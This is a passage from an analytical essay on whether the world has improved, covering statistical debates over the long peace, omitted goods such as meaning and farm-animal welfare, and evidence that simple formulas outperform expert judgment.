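The 93-year average gap between wars that killed at least five million people is probably too long for the modern world, because it covers many centuries when the world had a few hundred million people and a war could hardly kill that many. If death tolls are scaled to today's population, the average gap is 35 years. If such wars came at random, the chance of sixty years without one would be 52% with the longer gap and 18% with the shorter. Neither chance is low enough to establish a decline, but the quiet period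 looks more unusual with the shorter gap.

Cirillo and Taleb make stronger claims elsewhere. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, they call the long peace thesis "statistically invalid", and in a chapter of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they claim that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing. But a test that fails to find a decline doesn't establish that there was none.

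Clauset used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, from the public Correlates of War dataset. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths (at least 26,625). He then simulated histories in which the chance of a war being large never changed. Each simulation kept every war's starting year but drew its size at random from the 95 real sizes. In 62% of these histories, at least one period was as peaceful as 1940–2003, with no more than five large wars in 64 years. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be distinguishable from chance.

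The 62% is the chance of finding such a period *somewhere* in the record, which is the right number if people noticed the post-war years only because they were calm. But there are independent reasons to single out those years, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, and the chance of so few large wars in those particular years is only about 15%. This assumes a Poisson process with the record's average rate, which is 24 large wars in 181 years, or 8.5 per 64 years, and counts the chance of five or fewer.

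The result also depends on what one compares the peace with. Clauset's counts can be divided like this:

| Period | Large wars between states | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

If large wars had continued at their average rate from 1823–1939, there would have been about ten after 1939. There were five, which is what one would expect if the danger had halved. But at the 1823–1913 rate there would have been about six, so five is unremarkable. Much of the apparent improvement comes from including the terrible years 1914–1939 in the baseline. Clauset says his test can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one.

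Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, examined two centuries of conflict in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to *Trends in International Warfare*, the website of the project behind the book, he looked at how often conflicts begin, how lethal wars are, and how strongly the known causes of war lead to it. He found that extremely lethal wars are no less likely today than in the 1930s. The Modern War Institute at West Point quotes him as seeing no long-term decline "regardless of how you measure it".

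Braumoeller's figures do show a shorter-term decline. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he writes that the median rate at which conflicts begin quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, apart from jumps during the world wars, and then dropped by more than half. Ohio State's Mershon Center reports that he attributes any apparent decline in war to luck. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his own finding that the rate of new conflicts depends strongly on the international order, which changed a great deal around 1990.

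How to interpret even the quadrupling depends on what one divides by. Fifty states form 1,225 possible pairs, and 200 states form 19,900. If the number of states had grown that much while new conflicts quadrupled, the average pair would have become about four times less likely to fight. But Clauset warns against this calculation too, because pairs of countries don't start wars independently. Most pairs, such as Bolivia and Laos, have nothing to fight about, so adding more of them lowers the rate of conflict per pair without preventing any wars.

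### Pinker's reply and the evidence for a break

*Fooled by Belligerence* is Pinker's reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, written before Taleb's paper with Cirillo appeared. In it, Pinker calls the long peace "a fact about the past, not a prognostication of the future". He agrees that wars have heavy tails and that a catastrophic war remains possible. But he doubts that luck explains the peace, because other things changed too. Developed countries drafted fewer soldiers for shorter terms and spent less of their income on their armed forces, their leaders stopped discussing war with one another as a serious option, and conquest of territory almost disappeared.

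This evidence can support a stronger conclusion than a count of peaceful years. A man who has not crashed his car in ten years may have been lucky, but if he has also stopped drinking, we have reason to expect fewer crashes. But such conditions can reverse. Pinker gave a Russian invasion of Europe as an example of something that had become less likely, and Russia has since invaded Ukraine. One invasion doesn't show that he misjudged the odds at the time, but it removes some of the evidence he relied on.

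Pinker also points out that the chance of war can fall while the damage from the worst possible war rises. If the yearly chance of a world war fell from 2% to 1%, but nuclear weapons raised the likely death toll from 70 million to a billion, expected deaths would rise from 1.4 million to 10 million a year. Pinker doesn't think anyone can calculate such a total reliably, so he refuses to say whether the world has become safer overall.

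Later studies have found breaks in the historical record. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, arranged wars in order of their starting dates and let an algorithm divide the sequence into periods with different patterns of war sizes. The algorithm minimises

misfit within the periods + penalty for the number of breaks

so it adds a break only when the better fit is worth the penalty. Fagan and colleagues first tried many versions of this method on artificial heavy-tailed data, where they knew the right answer, and most versions failed. The combination they chose found breaks around 1910 and 1950 in the real data, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

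The breaks near 1910 and 1950 appeared in both raw deaths and deaths per head, so population growth can't explain them. They could mark the start and end of an unusually violent period, in which case the world after 1950 may not have been more peaceful than the nineteenth century. The method discards the gaps between wars, so it can detect changes in how large wars are but not in how often they begin.

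*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) used a simpler test on 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. For each possible break year, it compared the share of wars above various sizes before and after, and estimated the probability that the share had fallen. The average probability never exceeded 37% when size was measured in raw deaths, but it was above 66% for every possible break from 1940 onward when size was measured in deaths per head. The most likely break year on that measure was 1947. Van Weezel treats 66% as enough to call a decline likely, which is much lower than the usual 95%. The difference between the two measures suggests that wars have not grown in proportion to the world's population, rather than that they have shrunk.

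These findings are compatible with Clauset's. Fagan and van Weezel included civil wars, which gave them far more cases, and a change in the general pattern of war sizes can be weak evidence about the very largest wars. All of these datasets end by 2015, so they miss most of the recent violence. The war in Ukraine clearly counts as large by Clauset's definition, but one such war in the two decades after 2003 would still fit the rate he found for 1940–2003.

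### What a run of good years can show about risk

A run of good years can rule out a high risk. If a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an event has a constant probability *p* each year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years falls below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so after 81 years a constant yearly risk above 3.7% is hard to believe. After 67 years, Pinker argued in his answers to readers that the record suggested the likelihood was "probably very small". But a risk of 1% a year would have given a 51% chance of no nuclear war in those 67 years, and a 63% chance of one in the next hundred. The record does not distinguish that risk from one a hundred times smaller.

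The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If the risk was highest during the Cold War, as Pinker suspects, most of the evidence comes from those years and has little bearing on the risk today. The calculation also fails for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because anyone alive to check the record would find no such event.

Short-term trends are even weaker evidence. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) counted almost 75,600 deaths in 2019, the fewest since 2011. The following year's report, *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria* (Pettersson, Davies and colleagues, 2021), found that deaths had fallen for five years in a row before rising slightly in 2020. By UCDP's later count, deaths in 2022 were about four times as high as in 2019. Fewer people did die during the five-year decline, but the decline gave no sign of the sharp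 increase that followed.

Smaller conflicts can give some warning of a catastrophe. If Clauset's power law still holds, each war between states that passes 7,061 battle deaths has about a one in 60 chance of becoming as deadly as the Second World War. The chance of at least one war on that scale would then be 15% with ten such wars in a generation and 29% with twenty. Uppsala's count of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. Most of the eight may never become large enough for this formula to apply, and nuclear weapons may have changed the odds of escalation in either direction. But an increase in conflicts that could escalate is a reason to worry now, and it appears in the data many decades before a change in the frequency of world wars could.

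## What the figures leave out

Even perfect counts of child deaths, poor people and wars would cover only part of what people mean by a better world. Critics complain that the usual charts leave out loneliness, freedom, farm animals, dignity and a sense of purpose. Leaving out farm animals is a choice, because statisticians can count them, but nobody is sure how to measure the worth of a village's way of life. Some people would reject even complete charts because they disagree with Pinker about what is good.

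### An attempt at a full list

Holden Karnofsky, in *Has Life Gotten Better?*, a series of blog posts, tried to cover everything that matters to a human life. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, listed sixteen dimensions and looked for long-run data on each. For the last few centuries, his results come to this:

| Trend | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Consistent improvement | poverty, hunger, physical health, education |
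| Improvement, mostly with caveats or patchy data | violence, discrimination, treatment of children, use of time, self-assessed well-being, friendship, freedom |
| Mostly flat | mental health |
| Worse since 1990, no earlier data | addiction |
| Unknown | romantic relationships, job satisfaction, meaning |

In *Has life gotten better?*, Karnofsky concludes that nearly everything measurable over this period improved or at worst stayed flat, though he overlooks the row on addiction in his own table. He guesses that the unknown dimensions have improved too, because people now have far more choice of partners, jobs and causes. He also has the impression that characters in older television shows treat their spouses as more of a burden. He admits that such impressions are unreliable, and he had earlier set aside diaries and historians' descriptions because they leave too much room for interpretation.

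Improvement in eleven of the thirteen dimensions with data is weak evidence about the three without data, because the thirteen are not a random sample of the things that matter. Governments and charities have worked for two centuries to reduce hunger and illiteracy, but hardly any have tried to make marriages happier.

Karnofsky also drew a chart of average quality of life since the dawn of humanity, which he calls a subjective guess. It mostly plots the logarithm of world income per head. He thought nomadic life before farming had advantages that income misses, so he multiplied its income by four. He calls this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and says he kept the result well below today's level because he believes quality of life was that much lower. The chart therefore isn't evidence that life is better today than it was then.

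His main complaint about other writers is that their charts start too late. Only six of the 73 figures he checked in *Enlightenment Now* begin before 1700. He suspects that life got worse when people took up farming. He sees the recent improvement as a fact about a few unusual centuries that may not hold in general.

### Nature, freedom and loneliness

In his Quillette essay, Pinker explains that he chose to plot the most alarming environmental trend, carbon dioxide emissions, and four encouraging ones, including oil spills and protected areas. He grants that perhaps he should have added biodiversity and fresh water, but says he wanted to counter fatalism, not to summarise the state of the environment. That purpose is fair, but readers would learn little about the balance of good and bad trends. The mix depends on his selection, just as Gapminder's quiz scores depend on who picks the questions.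 Pinker also accepts that many human gains of the past 250 years harmed the planet.

Freedom can be only partly measured. Karnofsky found that democracies have multiplied since 1900 and that human rights scores have risen since 1946, but he found no systematic data on how common slavery has been. A count of democracies also gives Iceland as much weight as India, so it could rise in a decade when most people became less free.

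The older data on loneliness support Pinker. American high-school students have reported less loneliness since 1977, and people in richer countries are more likely to have someone they can count on. Karnofsky quotes the sociologist Claude Fischer, who reviewed forty years of surveys and found that Americans' ties to family and friends hardly changed between the 1970s and the 2000s. Pinker denies that there is a general epidemic of despair and cites a 38% fall in the world's suicide rate since 1994.

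*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports how 202,898 people in 22 countries rated their happiness, health, sense of meaning, character, relationships and finances. On average, scores were level between the ages of 18 and 49 and rose after that. Earlier research, mostly on life satisfaction, had found a U-shape, with young adults better off than the middle-aged. The researchers conclude that young people are not doing as well as they used to. They can't yet tell whether today's young adults will recover as they age, and partly for this reason, they plan to question the same people every year for five years.

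### Farm animals

Adding the missing figures on animals could reverse the conclusion. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 74% of the world's farmed land animals, about 23 billion at any time, live on factory farms. Farmed fish add perhaps 111 billion (range 39 to 216 billion). The measure is crude because official American definitions depend on how many animals a farm confines and for how long, but not on how much space each animal has.

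Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* puts the number of land animals slaughtered in 2024 at 87.9 billion, about 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Such counts omit the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

Official statistics record fish by weight, which hides part of the increase in the number of farmed fish killed. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divides the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of a fish at slaughter. Production rose about sixfold between 1990 and 2019, from 9 to 56 million tonnes, but the number killed rose ninefold, to 124 billion (range 78 to 171 billion), because the average fish got smaller. *Estimating global numbers of fishes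 caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) estimates that fishing boats catch another 1.1 to 2.2 trillion a year. Wild fish live freely until they are caught, so they matter less for a comparison of how animals live.

How much all this affects a judgment of progress depends on how much an animal counts. Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals* (2026), point out that animals can count for less than humans and still count for something. Suppose that modern progress has improved each of 8.3 billion human lives by an amount *g*, that life on a factory farm is bad by an amount *h*, and that an animal's welfare has weight *w* compared with a human's. Factory farms hardly existed before the twentieth century, so the harm cancels the human gain when

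*w* × 23 billion × *h* = 8.3 billion × *g*

If *g* and *h* are equal, that happens at a weight of 0.36. Including 111 billion fish lowers the weight to 0.06, with a range of about 0.03 to 0.13 because the number of fish is uncertain. Someone who gives a fish a hundredth of the weight of a person can still conclude that the world has improved, but probably not if they give it a tenth. Nobody knows how to measure the weight, and *h* is hardly easier to measure.

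Quartz raised the omission of animals when *Enlightenment Now* appeared, asking whether a seemingly exhaustive book had neglected a whole category of bad trends. In *Steven Pinker replies to our article on progress and meaning*, Pinker describes human flourishing as the ultimate good. Leaving animals out is consistent with that standard, and the conclusion is then that life has improved for people. Karnofsky, who largely agrees with Pinker about human life, calls factory farming "a massive negative development". He leaves animals off his chart because including them would make the overall trend too hard to judge.

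### Meaning in rich and poor countries

Karnofsky found no long-run data on whether people feel that their lives have meaning, but psychologists have compared countries at a single point in time. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener's *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* draws on the 2007 Gallup World Poll of more than 140,000 people in 132 countries. Life satisfaction was substantially higher in rich countries, but people in poor countries were more likely to say yes when asked, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?"

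*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a research synthesis, reports that people who see more meaning in their lives are usually more satisfied with them, but that countries with higher average meaning tend to have lower average satisfaction. The correlation between the national averages is modest, at −0.33, so either average accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other.

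Religion seems to explain much of why people in poorer countries report more meaning in life. Connor Wood, who summarised Oishi and Diener's study on the website Patheos, writes that Senegal, Yemen and Haiti were about equally poor, but people in Senegal and Yemen were more religious and reported much more meaning than Haitians did. Once Oishi and Diener took account of how religious countries were, national wealth no longer predicted meaning. Education, family size and individualism did not explain the pattern as well. When they analysed individual answers, however, they found that people in poorer countries still reported more meaning than equally religious people in richer ones.

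A yes-or-no question can't record how much meaning people find, and its wording may not translate well. But VanderWeele and colleagues asked two questions with answers from 0 to 10 and also found less meaning in richer countries, a relationship they called "particularly striking". They warn that people in different cultures may use such scales differently, and they don't claim that wealth destroys meaning. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, an analysis of 1.2 million people in 162 countries, also shows exceptions, with New Zealand and Canada scoring slightly higher for purpose than Indonesia.

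The other half of the finding, that people in rich countries are more satisfied, depends heavily on the question. Oishi and Diener measured satisfaction on a scale from the worst possible life to the best, like the Cantril Ladder. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* compares the ladder with more direct questions, using the same 22 countries as VanderWeele and colleagues. The correlations with GDP per head were:

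- Cantril Ladder: 0.58
- satisfaction with life: 0.05
- happiness: −0.08

Sweden ranked second on the ladder but near the middle on the other two measures, while Indonesia ranked first on those and fifth on the ladder. People may think mainly of money and security when they imagine the best possible life. With only 22 countries, though, the true correlation for satisfaction could lie anywhere from −0.38 to 0.46.

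None of this shows that meaning has declined over time. Karnofsky often uses differences between rich and poor countries as a clue to trends, assuming that the world has become more like its richer countries. By that reasoning, meaning has probably fallen, but the reasoning can be unreliable. Richer countries had higher suicide rates in Oishi and Diener's data, yet the world's suicide rate fell after 1994 as the world grew richer. Even the difference between countries is uncertain, because poor countries record suicides less completely.

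Whether a decline in meaning would be a loss is also debatable. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* suggests that religion mainly helps people cope with misery. If so, a fall in reported meaning as conditions improve might be like a fall in painkiller sales, a sign that fewer people need relief. A believer would reject that comparison, since she thinks her faith is true and valuable whether or not she is suffering.

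### Critics who want more than better data

The philosopher John Gray, who reviewed *Enlightenment Now* for the New Statesman, has long argued that scientific knowledge accumulates but gains in ethics and politics do not. A society that has abolished torture can bring it back. On this view, a rising line shows how things stand for the moment, and calling it the progress of civilisation wrongly implies that people have learned something they will keep. In his Quillette essay, Pinker responds to Gray directly only by naming him as an obvious example of writers who can't stand the ideals of modernity. He gives a better answer elsewhere in the essay, saying that progress comes from solving problems and that some aspects of life can go backwards. This accepts much of what Gray says about reversals but weakens his objection, because a bad decade doesn't undo the survival of children in the good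 decade before it.

Samuel Moyn, a historian of human rights, is more concerned with how people compare with one another. In *Not Enough* (2018), he distinguishes sufficiency, meaning that everyone has at least some minimum, from equality, and argues that human rights campaigners settled for sufficiency while inequality grew. If a servant's income rises from $10 to $20 a day and his employer's from $100 to $400, both are richer, but the employer now earns twenty times as much as the servant instead of ten. Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* that inequality is not in itself a part of well-being, and that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. Statisticians can measure both the minimum and the gap, so the dispute is about whether living far below others damages people's dignity even when they have enough to eat.

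Noah Carl and Bo Winegard, the editors of the magazine Aporia, argue that people evolved to find meaning in being useful to their group, and that future technologies could outdo humans in so many fields that many people would have nothing useful to do. Pinker replied that a world without hardship is impossible, because disease, conflict and unanswered questions will always remain, and people can find meaning in reducing the harm they do. Carl and Winegard answered that this misses their point, and they seem to be right. Problems give people a purpose only if someone needs their help in solving them. If machines treated every illness better than any doctor could, doctors would have much less to do even though people still got sick.

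Existing surveys give mixed support to the worry that people fare worse without useful work. VanderWeele and colleagues found that unemployed people scored 6.51 on their index of flourishing, compared with 7.20 for employees, though lost income must explain part of the gap. But people's sense of meaning generally rises with age, well past the age when most people retire. Retired people may find other ways to be useful, or draw on memories of when they were. Neither result shows what would happen to people who had never had useful work.

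Other critics defend particular ways of life. In a debate with Pinker, the writer Alain de Botton argued that Switzerland, though rich, healthy and peaceful, is not a worthy model for the world, because it does not ensure that its citizens appreciate Proust. Pinker suggested that the rest of the world might like the chance to decide that for itself. He gave a similar answer to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who had defended small-town values. He wrote that village life restricted women especially, and that a woman can now choose between staying close to her extended family and pursuing a career in a city.

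Having a choice helps people who want to leave a village more than those who want to stay, because village life depends on the other inhabitants. If most young people move away, a woman who stays can no longer choose the life her grandmother had. That is a loss, though preventing it would mean stopping the others from leaving.

### How far survival answers the objection

Pinker often gives a simpler reply, that people who are dead or starving can't enjoy any of the goods his critics miss. In his answer to Carl and Winegard, he says that once all eight billion people are as long-lived, safe and affluent as the Danes, we can turn to what TikTok does to teenagers.

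This shows that survival is necessary for a good life but not that it is sufficient. How strong the argument is depends on how many people still die young. Let *s* be the share of newborns who live to the age of five, and *q* the average worth of the lives of those who do. Counting an earlier death as zero, a newborn's prospects are

*s* × *q*

In 1800, *s* was at most about 0.57, and it is now 0.963. The average worth of a survivor's life would have to be at least 41% lower than it was in 1800 before a newborn's prospects became worse. Anyone who thinks that lost meaning outweighs the gains of the past two centuries has to believe in a loss at least that large. Adults also live longer now, which makes that view harder to defend.

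However, in a country where four in a thousand newborns die before the age of five, preventing all of those deaths would make up for a fall in *q* of only 0.4%. Survival is therefore a strong argument about the past and about the poorest countries today, but a weak one when people in a rich country ask whether their own lives are getting better, the case that troubles Carl and Winegard.

The remark about Denmark also assumes that the omitted goods can wait. Some can, since a country can build theatres after hospitals. But a language or species that disappears while a country grows rich will not return when people have time to care about it. VanderWeele and colleagues therefore ask how countries might develop without giving up meaning and purpose.

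### When the standard itself changes

Generations can also disagree about what is good. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an American born in 1940 who learned that morality meant churchgoing, chastity before marriage, hard work, love of country and avoiding drugs. By 2020, church membership had dropped from 75% to 50%, premarital sex had risen from 20% to 75%, and the share of men of prime working age outside the labour force had risen from 3% to 12%. Alexander argues that when such a person complains of moral decline, he may be accurately reporting how the country measures up to the standards he grew up with. Alexander found that the questions Mastroianni and Gilbert used to test whether morals had declined included none about sex, religion, drugs or hard work.

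A small example shows how both generations can be right. Suppose that morality consists only of churchgoing and fair treatment of minorities. On a scale from 0 to 100, the country scores 75 and 20 in 1940, and 50 and 80 in 2020. The older standard gives churchgoing nine-tenths of the weight, and the newer one gives fair treatment nine-tenths:

| Standard | Score for 1940 | Score for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
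| Older | 69.5 | 53 |
| Newer | 25.5 | 77 |

Each generation finds its own time better. Economists face the same problem when they compare living costs across decades, because the answer depends on whether they price the goods people used to buy or the ones people buy now.

Counts can refute part of Alexander's argument. Whether 2020 does worse than 1940 by 1940's standards is a factual question, and he accepts that it may not. If people in 1940 condemned adultery but often committed it, and their grandchildren stopped, the later period would be better by 1940's standards.

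Surveys could also test whether people see decline because standards have changed. If so, people should see decline mainly in the virtues that society has stopped prizing. But Mastroianni reports that people also see a decline in kindness and honesty, which Americans valued in 1940 and still value. This suggests that Alexander's explanation is incomplete, unless the meanings of "kindness" and "honesty" have also changed, which he thinks is possible.

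Data cannot establish which standard of progress is right. Marc Simard, commenting on Karnofsky's series, notes that a highly religious society would treat religious practice as one of the main measures of a good life and see its decline as a serious loss, yet Karnofsky's list does not include it. Pinker's disagreement with Nietzsche is more fundamental, because on Pinker's reading Nietzsche cared about the greatness of a few and not the welfare of the many. Child mortality figures would not persuade someone who held that view, and Pinker answers Nietzsche with a moral argument rather than data.

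Some disputes about values can become disputes about causes, though, and data help with those. VanderWeele and colleagues found that people who attended religious services more than once a week scored 7.67 on their index, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. If attendance causes part of that difference, even a secular reader has a reason to track attendance. Some improvements also count as progress under almost any standard. Alexander mentions that the Roman historian Livy, who thought his own age decadent, lived among people who wanted citizens to raise strong children. They would have counted the fall in child mortality as a gain, whatever they thought of the rest of modern life.

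### Whether intuition does better

People can notice a problem without data. Someone who walks through a shed of 50,000 hens may see at once that something is wrong, though no standard chart of progress includes it. But people's concern is not proportional to the size of the problem. Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* in 1975, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times (2023) that many people who care about cruelty think mainly of companion animals. The world has about 840 million cats and dogs and roughly 200 billion vertebrates raised for food.

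Intuition is also poor at judging what other people feel. According to Pinker, Americans think that fewer than half of their compatriots are happy, while about 90% say they are happy themselves. Some of the 90% may be overstating their happiness, but the gap is more than forty points. Memory distorts comparisons with the past, and Pinker quotes the jurist Richard Posner's complaint that people compare an idealised past with a demonised present. Old television shows give Karnofsky the opposite impression, that relationships have improved. Neither impression can settle the matter, because nobody has good long-run figures on how happy couples were.

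Intuition does better as a source of questions. Wood reports that Oishi and Diener took their idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor's claim that modern, wealthy societies offer people less meaning. Nobody could have tested such a broad impression with income or mortality data, but Gallup's question about purpose made a partial test possible. The results supported Taylor's claim when countries were compared with each other, but linked most of the difference to religion and did not show whether any country had lost meaning as it grew richer.

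## When fixed rules judge better than people

Someone who notices the right things may still be bad at combining them into a judgment. Psychologists have tested this for almost a century by giving experts and simple formulas the same cases and checking later which predictions were right more often. These studies are the strongest general evidence for preferring measures to intuition, although none tested judgments of a whole society.

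### Contests between experts and formulas

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace comparisons of fixed rules with human judgment back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, perhaps the hardest ones, while the count gave a prediction for every offender.

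More information did not necessarily help the experts. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. A formula predicted the same grades from only two facts, the student's school record and aptitude test score. The counsellors had both, along with personality tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

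A formula can predict better than experts even when it depends on the experts' own impressions. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' ratings, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman's figures imply that the scale predicted the response correctly for roughly 81% of 343 patients, compared with 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists.

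The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and the experts' apparent win in that study came from a statistical error. The book alarmed many clinicians and prompted numerous new studies. William Grove and colleagues later combined 136 of them, with 617 comparisons, in a meta-analysis published in full in 2000. The predictions covered medical diagnoses, success in training and the bankruptcy of firms, among other things.

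Grove and Meehl counted a win only when the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and the other 64 were ties. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate, a modest advantage. Experts tied or won in more than half of the studies, but they had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less. Their eight wins had nothing obvious in common, and judges with long experience did no better against the formulas than beginners. Journals may have left out studies that experts won, but experts would need 56 more wins to match the formulas.

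The newest large comparison, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2024), covers only crime. It combined 31 studies containing 45,673 judgments of how likely people were to offend. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. Tools that add up set risk factors predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgment did.

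The better method can still perform poorly. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* reports that, on average, only 41% of people such tools classed as high-risk went on to commit a violent offence. The tools were much more accurate for people they classed as low-risk, 91% of whom did not commit one.

### Why crude formulas are good enough

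Most of these formulas multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. The obvious way to choose the weights is regression, which finds the best fit to past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that much cruder weights also beat people. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes in four of the paper's examples, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. A "copy of the judge" is a formula whose weights imitate the judge's own past decisions.

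| Prediction | Judges | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

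Random weights beat the average judge in every row, as long as each cue pointed in the right direction. Equal weights did better still, and beat regression in every row but the first. Dawes explains that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per cue before its weights become more reliable than equal ones. The clinicians' study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per cue, while the studies of grades had nine students per cue.

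The bottom row is less reliable than the others because Dawes could assess the committee on only 23 of the 111 students. The committee's true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56.

Surprisingly, the table shows that rules built to copy human judges outperform those judges. A rule uses no information that the judge lacks, but it always gives the same answer to the same facts. People shown the same case twice often reach different verdicts, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that this noise must seriously reduce the accuracy of human judgments.

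Formulas also leave out details that impress people without predicting anything. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he had come to know each of them. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he was just as confident in the next interview. He called this the illusion of validity.

A consistent rule can beat a judge who knows more. Suppose, for example, a student's later success depends on test score, grades and references, each on a scale from 0 to 5, and the correct weights are 3, 2 and 1. The judge knows these weights, but his mood moves each score up or down by a few points. An equal-weight rule adds the three numbers.

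| Student | Test, grades, references | Later success | Equal-weight sum | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 2 | 22 | 10 | 22 − 2 = 20 |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | 19 | 8 | 19 + 5 = 24 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 16 | 9 | 16 − 2 = 14 |
| D | 2, 2, 3 | 13 | 7 | 13 − 3 = 10 |
| E | 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 6 | 10 + 2 = 12 |

The equal-weight rule puts one pair of students in the wrong order (B and C), and the judge puts two pairs in the wrong order (A and B, D and E). The rule's correlation with later success is 0.90, and the judge's is 0.81.

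This does not depend on a lucky choice of students. If the three cues are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the equal-weight sum and later success is

(3 + 2 + 1) / √(3 × 14) = 0.93

where 14 is 3² + 2² + 1². The judge's correlation is the square root of the share of variance in his scores that is not noise. He therefore loses to the equal-weight rule as soon as noise makes up more than a seventh of that variance. Real judges seem to exceed this limit. If their departures from their own copies contained no useful information, noise made up roughly 18% of the variance for the clinicians in Dawes's table and 56% for the Illinois students.

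Equal weights work only if the cues are on a common scale. Undergraduate grades run from about 3 to 4 for serious applicants and test scores from about 500 to 800, so a plain sum would in effect ignore the grades. Dawes therefore converts each cue into its distance from the average, in standard deviations, before adding them. Indicators of progress need the same conversion, because adding life expectancy in years to income in dollars would in effect measure only income.

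### When people do better

Meehl himself described a case in which nobody should trust the formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he has just broken his leg. The injury will keep him at home, but broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them among the formula's cues.

People often see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its errors involve real exceptions. Someone who overrules it in only those 20 cases raises the number of correct predictions to 820. But if he also overrules it in 100 ordinary cases, he spoils 80 correct predictions and fixes 20 wrong ones, so the total falls to 760. Criminal justice agencies often let staff overrule a risk tool, and on the whole this seems to have made the predictions worse. Dawes adds that exceptions also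 harm people who go unnoticed. When a college admits a weaker applicant for a special talent, it turns away a stronger one whose own talents nobody looked for.

The aid cuts of 2025 may be a "broken leg" for forecasts of child mortality, meaning an unusual fact that justifies overriding the rule. A forecaster who extended the trend from 2015 to 2024 would have predicted a further fall, while anyone who read that donors were withdrawing money from clinics had good reason to doubt it. But people who followed the news in earlier years also read about wars, droughts and epidemics, and the global child mortality rate kept falling through nearly all of them.

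Some experts also have skilled intuition that does not depend on rare facts. Klein found that fire crew commanders usually consider only one plan, imagine how it would unfold, and change it if they foresee trouble. Nurses caring for newborns could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but detailed interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

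Kahneman and Klein, who began as opponents, came to agree on when expert intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate. Collins, in *Expertise*, points out that most of the experts who lost to formulas lacked one of these conditions. Admissions officers, for example, rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done.

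The evidence for skilled intuition differs from Meehl's. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and seldom compare the experts' judgments with a formula's. Their studies show that a good commander is better than a novice, but not that he would beat a formula with the same information.

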